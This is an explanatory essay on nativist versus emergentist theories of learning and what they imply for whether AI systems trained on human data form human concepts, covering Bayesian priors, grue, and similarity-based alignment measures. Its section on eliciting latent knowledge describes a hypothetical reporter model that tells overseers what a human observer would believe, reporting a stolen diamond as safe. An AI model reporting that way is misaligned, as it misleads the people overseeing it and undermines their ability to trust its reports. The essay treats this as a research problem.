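# Whether AI trained on human data inherits human concepts and values, under nativist and emergentist theories of learning

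## Two theories of human learning and the question they raise about AI

Nativists hold that the human mind starts out with knowledge or specialised ways of learning that it did not get from experience. Their opponents hold that a few general learning processes, working on experience, produce most of what adults know. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, traces the dispute to Plato, Descartes and Leibniz, who believed in inborn knowledge, and to Locke and Hume, who derived every concept from experience. Descartes thought God had placed this knowledge in the soul, while present-day nativists attribute it to natural selection. Cognitive scientists now continue the dispute using computer models and experiments on infants.

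More recently, the dispute has come to seem relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Developers train these systems on huge amounts of human writing, images and computer code. Alignment would be much easier if this training gave the systems human concepts, and whether it does appears to depend on how people come to have those concepts.

### Induction, inductive bias and priors

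When a parent points at an animal in the park and says "dog", the child has to work out what the word covers. It could be all dogs, all four-legged animals, or only this spaniel, and the example fits each guess. This is induction, or reasoning from evidence that does not settle the answer. A child who guesses "all dogs" must have preferred that guess for some reason other than the example. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the data equally well.

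Probability theory gives the idea an exact form. Suppose a learner assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h) before seeing any data. This is the prior, and it expresses the learner's inductive bias. The likelihood, p(d | h), is the probability of seeing data d if h is true. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the learner should assign to h after seeing the data:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

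The numerator multiplies a hypothesis's prior by its fit, and this product determines how the hypotheses compare. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration and only makes the results add up to one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the prior and the data trade off. Suppose the child considers only two meanings, "dogs" and "four-legged animals", and gives each a prior of 0.5. Dogs make up a quarter of the four-legged animals in the neighbourhood, and the parent picks examples at random from whatever the word covers. Each example is then certain to be a dog if the word means "dogs", but has a one in four chance of being a dog if it means "four-legged animals". After seeing one dog, the child should give "dogs" a probability of 0.8, and after three, more than 0.98. A child who began with a prior of only 0.1 on "dogs" would reach 0.31 after one dog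 and 0.88 after three, so three examples narrow the gap between the two children from 0.4 to about 0.1.

Data do not always override a learner's prior. A child learning a word might consider two meanings, "dogs" and "dogs, and also a certain animal that nobody in this town will ever meet". Every example the child sees fits both equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays where the prior set it. Two learners with different priors could then agree on every case they have met and still disagree on a new one. Much of the worry about AI concepts is about this possibility.

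### The two papers of 2010

In 2010 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two papers side by side, each partly a reply to the other. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues argue that people learn by probabilistic inference over structured hypotheses such as trees, grammars and causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what). This view is known as the structured probabilistic account. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues defend the emergentist account, which holds that the structure in thought and behaviour results from many simple processes shaped by experience, such as adjusting connection weights. Their main tool is connectionism, the modelling of the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, which are the ancestors of today's AI networks.

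On the structured account, a concept has a place in an explicit structure. "Mammal", for instance, is a branch of a tree, with "horse" and "dolphin" further out along it. Griffiths and colleagues support this account with experiments in which people learn that horses, cows and dolphins share some property and then judge whether all mammals have it. Researchers can compare these judgments with the predictions of two models, one that reasons over a tree of species and one that reasons over a flat map of similarities. The tree model's predictions are closer for animals. The map model's are closer when people learn that a kind of Native American artefact is found near Houston, Durham and Orlando, and judge whether it is found near all major American cities. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that people use different structures for different subjects, and that a theory should let researchers discover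 which structure people use rather than fix one in advance.

McClelland and colleagues compare human concepts to the passages in an anthill. Some nests have an elaborate architecture, though no ant has a blueprint. The passages are a by-product of ants carrying grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up. On their view, the words "concept" and "hypothesis" likewise describe an outcome, sometimes usefully and sometimes misleadingly. The underlying machinery contains graded patterns of activity, and nothing in it corresponds to either word. Their main illustration is a network built by Rogers and McClelland, which receives pairs such as "canary" and "can" and must produce the valid completions, here "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". The learning procedure compares the output with the right answer and adjusts every connection to reduce the difference. Over many rounds, the network first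 comes to treat plants differently from animals and later separates the kinds of animal from one another, without being given a taxonomy. It also makes childlike mistakes along the way. For example, a network trained on many examples of dogs passes through a stage of naming a goat "dog".

Each side has a case that it thinks the other cannot explain. Griffiths and colleagues describe a child who believes that dolphins are fish until an adult tells her that they are mammals. They argue that a learner with an explicit tree of species can move one branch and revise many inferences at once, while a connectionist network cannot easily reorganise itself after hearing a sentence. McClelland and colleagues reply that people cannot really do this either. In their view, a person can memorise the sentence in a moment, but deep reorganisation takes years, and the new understanding coexists with the old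 beliefs. They add that real domains do not fit such tidy structures. For example, predatory birds, fish and mammals share properties that their prey lack, a pattern that a tree of species does not capture.

Their other example comes from infants. Babies of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy at place A will reach for A again after watching someone hide it at B. The traditional explanation is that they lack the hypothesis that objects exist independently of their own actions. Yet the error can occur when there is no toy at all, and it can disappear when the experimenter shifts the baby's posture, which suggests that habits of reaching produce it. These findings are good evidence about reaching, but weaker evidence about whether infants have innate expectations about objects, which other tasks might reveal.

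Neural networks have done better since 2010 than Griffiths and colleagues expected. At the time, they could point out that almost all machine learning combined explicit structure with statistics, but that is no longer true. Language models now take instruction in plain sentences, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) themselves argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks show symbol-like abilities. This weakens the dolphin argument as a claim about what networks can do, but leaves open how children do it.

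The disagreement is also partly about levels of description. Griffiths and colleagues claim that Bayes' rule describes the problem the mind solves, not that people run the rule in their heads. They show that the same description fits a standard neural network. Under Bayes' rule, the most probable hypothesis h given data d is the one that minimises −log p(d | h) − log p(h). If h is a setting of the network's weights, its error on the training data corresponds to −log p(d | h), and a preference for small weights corresponds to −log p(h). A network therefore has a prior whether or not its builder thought about one. McClelland and colleagues accept that a network's range of possible weights resembles a space of hypotheses, but they emphasise the differences. For example, a network never has to choose one structure over another and can settle on a blend.

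### Structured and innate are separate questions

The tutorial *Learning structured representations* separates the question of whether knowledge takes the form of trees and grammars from the question of whether it is learned. It describes a "historical divide" between the linguist Noam Chomsky and his allies, who combined structured representations with innate knowledge, and connectionists such as McClelland and David Rumelhart, who combined unstructured representations with learning. That history gives some reason to associate the structured account with nativism and the emergentist account with its opposite, but structured representations can also be learned.

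Griffiths and colleagues say explicitly that their approach does not commit in advance to any class of representations or inductive biases. A modeller can try a strong prior or a weak one and see which matches human behaviour. The learner can also acquire its own biases. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties twenty bags of marbles and finds that ten held only black marbles and ten only white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the rest are black too. One marble is enough to justify this only because she has learned from the earlier bags that each bag is uniform in colour. Kemp and colleagues call this kind of abstract knowledge an overhypothesis, and it sets up the hypotheses at the level below.

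Their model has three levels. The lowest describes the mix of colours in each bag. The middle level describes bags in general by two quantities: β, the overall share of black marbles, and α, which is small when individual bags tend to be uniform and large when each bag resembles the whole collection. The modellers set the top level by hand, as a weak expectation about α and β. The model infers the lower two levels together by applying Bayes' rule to all the bags it has seen. For given values of α and β, after one black marble is drawn from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is (αβ + 1)/(α + 1). With β at 0.5, this is about 0.95 when α is 0.1 and 0.58 when α is 5. A learner that has seen mostly uniform bags therefore infers much more from one marble than a learner that has seen mostly mixed ones.

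Children appear to do something similar with words. Two-year-olds who learn a name for a new object extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture, which 20-month-olds do not yet do. Kemp and colleagues regard this shape bias as learned, although it looks like the sort of constraint a nativist would call innate, and their model learns it in the same way as it learns about marbles. Linda Smith, who is also one of McClelland's co-authors, led a study that taught 17-month-olds the names of four artificial categories. After eight weeks, the children showed the shape bias earlier than usual.

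But learning the middle level required a fixed top level, and learning that top level would require another above it, so the regress has to stop somewhere. Kemp and colleagues say that some overhypotheses must be innate, and they would keep adding levels until the top one is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. Hierarchical Bayesian learning therefore reduces what must be innate but does not eliminate it.

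Emergentists, in turn, accept that learning starts with some biases. McClelland and colleagues say that their networks have inductive biases that come from the architecture and the learning procedure and apply to any subject matter. They also allow that a modeller could build in biases about particular content, although connectionists have mostly chosen not to. Carruthers, who uses "innate" to mean "unlearned", thinks that every party accepts some innate learning mechanism, because no one can learn how to learn from nothing. In his view, the disagreement is over how many such mechanisms there are and how specialised they are. Nativists like Carruthers can cite the Saharan desert ant. After a meandering search for food, it walks straight home across featureless ground by keeping a running total of its headings and distances. This looks like a mechanism built for one job. Carruthers also warns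 against equating "innate" with "unalterable", since people find bitter tastes aversive from birth and many come to enjoy them.

That leaves four combinations, and the tutorial names holders for only three. It names no one who combines graded representations with rich innate knowledge. The combination is coherent, and engineers have built something like it. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths trained a Bayesian prior over symbolic hypotheses into an ordinary neural network before giving it any natural language. The resulting network could learn from a handful of examples, as Bayesian models do, and also from millions of words of text, as neural networks do. McCoy and Griffiths do not offer it as a theory of the infant mind. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to the debate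 over language models and linguistics, comes closer to offering one. It argues that the biases of large networks resemble soft Bayesian priors, which favour some hypotheses without ruling out the others, and that biases of this kind in people "may well be innate".

| | Rich innate knowledge of particular domains | Mostly learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit structure** | Chomsky; Carruthers | Kemp and colleagues |
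| **Graded patterns** | No theorist in the tutorial; McCoy and Griffiths built an example | McClelland and colleagues |

The entries are matters of degree. Kemp and colleagues keep an innate top level, and Carruthers gives learning plenty to do.

### From human learning to AI

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network receives text cut into tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and predicts each token from those before it. After a prediction, the learning algorithm adjusts the connection weights so that the network would have given the actual next token a higher probability. The canary network also learned by predicting, comparing and adjusting, but developers now routinely train language models on trillions of tokens, a far larger scale. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further using examples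 of good answers, feedback on the model's own answers, and rewards, for instance for solving a mathematical problem whose answer a program can check. Post-training mostly shapes how the model uses its knowledge of the world, most of which comes from pretraining.

A system trained in this way meets a great deal of what people have written. It does not have a human brain, body or childhood, and it has no human ancestors. Set beside the two theories, this suggests two inferences:

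- "if human biases are innate, networks trained on human data will form alien concepts"
- "if they emerge from data, such networks will form human ones"

On the nativist view, evolution gave people the biases that select "dog" from the countless hypotheses that fit the same data equally well. A network without those biases may select a different hypothesis, and its training text may never reveal the difference. On the emergentist view, the data contain enough structure to lead any capable learner to roughly the same concepts and values as people.

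Neither conditional is as clear as it sounds. Everyone in the dispute accepts that some human biases are innate, so the "if" clause of the nativist conditional has to be about the particular biases that determine which concepts people form. The phrase "emerge from data" doesn't specify whose data, and a child's experience is very different from a trillion tokens of text. The world itself might also lead very different learners to the same concepts, in which case the origin of human biases would matter less than both conditionals imply.

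Alignment depends heavily on which concepts a network forms, because a system can only pursue a goal as its own concepts represent it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. It used the right word and gave mostly plausible answers, but if a system with that concept were told to protect wolves, it would try to protect snow. To check what goal a system is pursuing, people also have to translate its internal concepts into familiar ones, which may not be possible.

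An AI system can also misread a person. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food outlet. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she does not know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the outlet. An observer who assumes she sees the map as it really is will conclude that she likes fast food. The researchers simulated this problem in small grid mazes. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences was confidently wrong, while one that also inferred the walker's picture of the maze got the preferences right and came closer to the judgements of 100 human participants. They also derived a limit on the loss this error can cause, which rises steeply the further ahead the walker plans. Alice arguably lacks only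 a fact about a door, which is a milder problem than an alien concept. An observer with no concept of a door would presumably do worse at inferring her preferences.

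## What it means for a network to share a human concept

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks the easier question of what someone who has one can do. A person with the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably which things are metros, and a child with the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has the concept only in part.

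The same approach gives three tests of whether a network shares a human concept:

- The prediction test: can the network predict how people apply the concept?
- The similarity test: does the network match people's judgements about which items are alike?
- The new-case test: does the network extend the concept as people do to cases unlike those it learned from?

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. Freiesleben imagines a network that sorts pictures of sweaters from pictures of shoes, and points out that it could do this by the fabric's texture. Most sweaters are knitted and most shoes are not, so the network would pass the prediction test on ordinary pictures. But given a woollen sweater, a silk sweater and a woollen slipper, people would probably pair the two sweaters, while the network would pair the two woollen items. It would also label a knitted shoe "sweater".

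School exams work because people who answer a few questions about a concept correctly usually understand it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and calls the correct one f\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that any human interpretation that gets them all right must be f\*. This guarantee covers only human interpretations. If a network can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have an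 interpretation other than f\*.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got about 40% of the tasks wrong when producing or editing an example, and more than a quarter wrong when judging whether an example was valid, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

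Newer models may well do better on these tasks. A more lasting objection is that people who can define a concept cannot always use it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number. This looks more like a slip than a misunderstanding, so it does not explain away the models' failures. But a fair comparison has to count how often people who define a concept correctly fail at the same tasks.

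### Reporting what a network represents, or predicting a person

A network can also pass the prediction test by modelling the people who use a concept. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem in which this possibility is central. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's view and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan that looks good on camera might involve a fake diamond or a hacked camera. The owners want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure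 of the answer.

Training could produce either of two reporters. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether people would count it as inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In the training cases, people know the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not distinguish between them. If the people labelling the cases sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

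The human simulator passes the prediction test perfectly. It must contain some model of how people apply the concept "in the vault", but it does not apply that concept to the predictor's information about the diamond. It would even pass the new-case test if researchers compared its answers with those of people who have seen only the video. The researchers have to compare them with the answers people would give if they knew the facts. A human simulator has to give the same answer in two worlds that look the same on camera, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is therefore to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening.

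The vault is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues analyse it by assuming that the predictor reasons over a tidy graph of probabilities, which real networks probably do not. But the worry applies quite directly to language models, because pretraining rewards them for predicting what people write, including when those people are mistaken.

Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a learned concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and removing or altering it changes what the network does with the concept. Much of the evidence he reviews meets only the first condition. One well-known project looked inside image classifiers for single units that respond to things like aeroplanes. Even in its best examples, the region that activated the unit overlapped only about 30% with the region where people saw the object. In follow-up work, removing such units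 reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but don't store the human ones in single units. His evidence is mostly about image classifiers, and he expects networks that generate images or text to be more promising.

### How researchers measure similarity

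Researchers have applied the similarity test on a larger scale than the other tests. A common method is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. This avoids a problem with ratings, where one person's 7 out of 10 may be another person's 5. Martin Hebart and colleagues gave the task to 12,340 people online, using photographs of 1,854 objects from the THINGS collection, and gathered 4.7 million choices.

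To score a network on the same triplets, researchers need a number for how similar its representations of any two items are. In the simplest version, which *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses, the network's choice is whichever item is left out of its most similar pair, and its score is the share of triplets on which it agrees with the person. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, instead convert the similarities into probabilities. For a triplet of wolf, dog and sheep, where S is the similarity of a pair, the probability of picking the sheep is:

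exp(S(wolf, dog)/T) / [exp(S(wolf, dog)/T) + exp(S(dog, sheep)/T) + exp(S(wolf, sheep)/T)]

The temperature T controls how consistent the choices are. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0 in the order shown and T is 1, the model picks the sheep 67% of the time, the wolf 24% and the dog 9%. A higher T would make these percentages more even. Some inconsistency is realistic, because people often disagree about triplets. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, the majority choice of the other 29 matched a given person's choice only 67.8% of the time. The best score a model can get is therefore about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing.

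Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Researchers measure how dissimilar each pair of items is for people, do the same for the network, and correlate the two lists, each of which has n(n − 1)/2 entries for n items. The method does not require matching parts of the network to parts of the brain, so it works for systems that are built very differently. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that used RSA to compare electrode recordings from a monkey with brain scans from a human.

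Take four animals, which make six pairs. The numbers below are invented, with people's dissimilarities on a scale of 0 to 10 and the network's on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| dog – horse | 2 | 0.3 |
| salmon – trout | 1 | 0.2 |
| dog – salmon | 8 | 0.7 |
| dog – trout | 8 | 0.8 |
| horse – salmon | 9 | 0.8 |
| horse – trout | 8 | 0.8 |

The average is 6 for people and 0.6 for the network. Subtracting the average from each number, multiplying the two results for each pair, and adding up the products gives 4.8. The sums of the squared differences are 62 for people and 0.38 for the network. The correlation is 4.8/√(62 × 0.38), or about 0.99, and the difference in scales does not affect it.

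Now suppose two networks both produce this column of numbers. Network A does so because it separates mammals from fish, and network B because it separates land animals from water animals. No comparison of these four animals can tell them apart. A dolphin can:

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog – dolphin | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| horse – dolphin | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| salmon – dolphin | 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
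| trout – dolphin | 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Over all ten pairs, network A's correlation with people is still 0.99, while network B's falls to 0.67. Both networks passed the similarity test on the original four animals, but only A passes the new-case test.

The drop is large here because the dolphin is in four of the ten pairs. Among 100 animals, it would be in 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2%, and misplacing it would hardly change the score. A high correlation over many items is therefore compatible with a serious mistake about any one of them.

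Human similarity judgements also vary. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence that they are asymmetric and depend on context. For example, visitors to an aquarium might well group a dolphin with a trout. A table with one similarity score per pair cannot represent asymmetry or context, so a network could lose points for missing a distinction that people make only some of the time.

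Different measures can also give opposite results for the same two systems. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression, which tries to reconstruct one system's activity from the other's, would rate them as identical because both contain the same information. RSA would rate them as very different because the signal with more neurons dominates the distances. Neither result is wrong, because the two methods measure different properties. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using several measures where possible and checking whether the conclusion holds across them.

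### What makes language models score higher

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) investigated which design choices make a language model's representations more like people's. They tested 77 models with public weights and between 100 million and 42 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights). They selected 128 concrete objects from THINGS, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". Each model answered about 35,000 questions of the form "which item is most similar to x: y or z?" An algorithm then used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, so that objects the model had judged similar were close together.

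A Procrustes transformation rotates, resizes and shifts the points in a model's space to fit those in a space built from human judgements as closely as possible. The alignment score is R² = 1 − (remaining squared error / total squared variation in the human space), so a perfect match scores 1.

A regression that predicts a model's alignment score from its design has an R² of 0.78. The design choices, together with the model's family, therefore account for 78% of the variation in alignment between models. The R² does not measure how human the models' representations are.

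Instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of alignment. It raised the alignment score by about 0.13 with the other factors held constant. Developers had published versions of a few models from several stages of post-training. In these models, alignment rose after training on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, and changed less after training with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Larger models scored higher on average, but not detectably so after controlling for the other factors. Pretraining on images as well as text made no difference before controlling for the other factors and was associated with slightly lower alignment afterward. But the sample included few models trained this way, and Studdiford and colleagues warn against relying on this result.

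The effect of instruction tuning is hard to interpret because Studdiford and colleagues inferred each model's representations from its answers, and a model that is bad at following instructions will give noisy answers whatever it represents. Alignment correlated at 0.68 with scores on a separate test of instruction following. Post-training may therefore have changed the models' concepts, or only made concepts already learned in pretraining easier to access. The answers also don't rule out a human simulator, a model that answers "which is most similar?" by predicting what a person would choose. Comparing internal activity directly would help, but Studdiford and colleagues decided against it because there is no agreed way to pick the corresponding parts of different models.

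Two comparisons added later also make the score harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some of the open models, although it is much more capable. FastText, a small and much older program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on its use in text, scored notably high, although it cannot answer a question or follow an argument about lions. Evidently, a system can do well on the similarity test by using the statistics of word use, with very little ability to do anything with the concepts.

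*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes another study that found high similarity. Du and colleagues analysed odd-one-out judgements of all 1,854 THINGS objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model that also accepts images. They described each set of judgements with 66 dimensions. Many of the models' dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being related to animals, and the models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one. The finding that language models organise everyday objects much as people do therefore seems fairly robust.

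### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Studdiford and colleagues only rotated, resized and shifted a model's space. Many studies alter the space much more by learning a matrix W that reweights and mixes a network's features until its similarities match human judgements as closely as possible. They then test the result on new images. For a network with 1,000 features, W has a million adjustable numbers. This approach is reasonable because a network might contain the right features in the wrong proportions, but it makes it unclear whether a good match comes from the network or from the fitting.

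Avitan and Golan tested this with 20 vision models. Fitting W to 4.5 million human judgements brought several very different models close to the limit set by human disagreement, and none was clearly best. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial odd-one-out choices as inconsistent as people's, and tested how well each of the 20 models could predict these choices with a newly fitted W. The model that generated the choices should predict them best.

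The procedure often failed to identify the model that had generated the data. It was right less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Picking a model at random would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic. In particular, the procedure repeatedly chose a version of OpenAI's CLIP for data that other models had generated. The models that the fitting had changed most were the hardest to identify. Giving every model the same number of adjustable features did not help. Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but made every model worse at predicting people's responses.

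Real studies are in a worse position than this simulation because the human mind is not one of the candidates. Winning the comparison therefore shows that a network is a useful predictor after adjustment, but is weaker evidence that its own representations are the most human-like. Avitan and Golan suggest, among other things, choosing stimuli on which the models disagree, such as the dolphin above. More triplets of dogs, horses, salmon and trout would never have separated network A from network B.

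### What a high score justifies

Measured agreement between people and language models can depend heavily on the level of detail. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several language models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. When they averaged the ratings within each type of sentence, GPT-4's averages correlated with people's at roughly 0.6 to 0.9. When they used RSA to compare how people and models placed individual sentences relative to one another, agreement was generally lower, especially for idioms and slang, and it was close to zero for a small Llama model on sarcastic sentences. Larger models in Google's Gemma series did no better than smaller ones.

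Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations. However, both of their measures are based on the same ratings, and neither uses a model's internal representations. They found that averages can agree while the judgements behind them differ. The size of the gap between humans and models is also uncertain. In their first study, two groups of people agreed with each other at 0.95 or above on the RSA measure, far ahead of any model. In the second, where the models received more precise instructions, they put human agreement at 0.75 to 0.85, and GPT-4 reached 0.60 to 0.85.

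A high similarity score is good evidence that a network groups ordinary items of the kind tested much as people do. Researchers could reasonably use such a network to guess how people would sort another hundred household objects. But the score does not show that the network's concept of "mammal" includes dolphins, or that its answer to "is the diamond safe?" depends on the diamond itself. To learn that, researchers would have to test cases where the plausible concepts give different answers, and compare the network with people who know the facts. To learn whether the network acts on the concept, they would also have to alter its internal representation and see whether its behaviour changes.

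## The argument that innate structure makes AI concepts alien

The nativist inference about AI is that networks without innate human biases will form alien concepts. It rests on four premises:

1. Data leave concepts underdetermined, because many hypotheses about what a concept covers fit everything the learner has seen.
2. People settle the matter by innate biases.
3. Neural networks have different biases.
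4. The data that networks learn from do not supply what is missing.

If all four are true, a network will sometimes settle on a hypothesis that people would reject, and its concept will differ from theirs in cases the data did not cover. The word "alien" overstates this conclusion, since the two concepts might agree on almost everything. The argument also requires that the biases favor different hypotheses, because two learners with different biases can still prefer the same one.

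### Grue

Nelson Goodman, the philosopher behind the marble example, invented the word "grue" to show that evidence alone does not settle what to expect. An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, the evidence is 1,000 observed emeralds, all green. The natural conclusion is that all emeralds are green. But each of the 1,000 is also grue, so the same reasoning supports the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, which means the next one found should be blue.

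It is hard to say what is wrong with inferring that the next emerald will be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a time and that of "green" does not, but this difference depends on which words people start with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which covers things observed before now that are blue and all other things that are green, would have to mention a time to define "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the general problem as distinguishing projectible predicates, which learners can safely extend to new cases, from non-projectible ones. Goodman's answer was that "green" is projectible because people have used it in many more past predictions. If he is right, the distinction depends on human habit, and a network trained on human writing is exposed to a good deal of it.

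Children learning grammar may face a natural version of the problem. Carruthers describes a study by Leddon and Lidz of sentences containing "herself". The word can only refer to Jane in "Sally knew how proud of herself Jane was", but it can refer to either woman in "Sally knew which picture of herself Jane put on the wall". Four-year-olds know this. Yet when Leddon and Lidz searched more than 10,000 phrases of the relevant type in speech to children, they found none that contained a word like "herself". A rule that lets "herself" refer to Sally in the second sentence fits that sample as well as a rule that forbids it.

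Carruthers concludes that children bring some grammatical knowledge to the task, though he concedes that no argument of this kind has convinced everyone. An empiricist might reply that children generalise from other constructions they have heard. This would be a good reply to the claim that the knowledge is innate, but it doesn't remove the underdetermination, because children would still need some reason to generalise from those constructions and not others.

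### When data overcome a prior

How long a difference in priors lasts depends on whether the data favour one hypothesis over its rivals. This is easiest to see with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after seeing d = odds before × p(d | h) / p(d | not h)

Suppose a believer starts with odds of 1000:1 on a hypothesis and a doubter with odds of 1:1000. Each observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so it doubles both learners' odds. After 10 observations, the doubter's odds have grown by a factor of 1,024, to just past even. After 17, they are about 131:1, a probability above 99%, and the believer's are about 131 million to one. The believer's odds are still a million times the doubter's, but both learners are now nearly certain of the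 hypothesis and will make almost the same predictions.

If the evidence were weaker, with each observation favouring the hypothesis by a factor of only 1.01, the doubter would need 695 observations to pass even odds. If both hypotheses fit every training case equally well, as in the example of the animal that nobody in town will ever meet, the factor is 1 and more observations do not reduce the disagreement.

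Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, gives an example in which more data does help. A learner sees ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and has to predict new ones. One learner considers only straight lines, another considers quadratic curves, and a third considers eighth-degree polynomials, which can bend many more times. Each picks the curve that best fits the points. The expected squared error at any position is then:

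noise + bias² + variance

Bias here has a narrower meaning than inductive bias. It is the gap between the true curve and the learner's average prediction over many possible sets of data. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one set to another. Straight lines have high bias because they cannot follow the curve. The eighth-degree polynomials have low bias but very high variance, because they bend to fit the noise. With 100 points instead of ten, the choice between quadratics and eighth-degree polynomials hardly matters.

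But all the points in this example come from one range of positions, and Griffiths tests predictions only within that range. Two fitted polynomials that nearly coincide there can diverge rapidly outside it. More data weakens the influence of a learner's biases within the range the data cover, but may have little effect on that influence outside it.

Griffiths connects this trade-off to the dispute over human learning. Theorists who favour strong, specialised biases tend to emphasise how little data learners get, because good guesses from little data require biases that suit the problem. Those who favour weak, general biases emphasise flexibility across many problems, which is feasible when data are plentiful. How much innate structure people need therefore depends partly on how much data children get.

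### What infants know and how much children hear

Carruthers argues that infants have a "naïve physics system" for tracking objects and predicting what happens when they collide. Other early systems pick out agents and estimate numbers. Infants expect agents to take efficient routes to their goals, and newborns may be able to tell a group of 5 things from a group of 10. Much of the evidence Carruthers cites comes from measuring how long infants look at an outcome. They look longer when it conflicts with their expectations, such as when there are 10 objects behind a screen where there should be 20. In their 2025 paper on symbols, Griffiths and colleagues also accept that babies have biases toward tracking objects and inferring causes.

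Empiricists can reply that early knowledge can still be learned. A baby a few months old has spent hundreds of waking hours looking at things, and almost every scene contains evidence that objects persist. Carruthers treats early appearance as one of three kinds of evidence for innateness, along with universality among humans and usefulness to our ancestors, and does not think it settles the matter alone. The looking-time method also has known pitfalls. But findings with newborns are harder to explain by learning, and it would be surprising if evolution had given babies no head start in learning about objects.

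It is less clear how much that head start determines adult concepts. When a toy duck goes behind a screen and a toy truck of roughly the same size comes out, young infants show no surprise. Carruthers explains that the physics system tracks an object's speed and direction but not what the object is. So this innate system does not contain the concept of a duck or a truck. It may help a child form these concepts by dividing the scene into objects, but the child still has to learn to tell ducks from other birds. Children presumably also have to learn most of the concepts that people would want an AI system to share.

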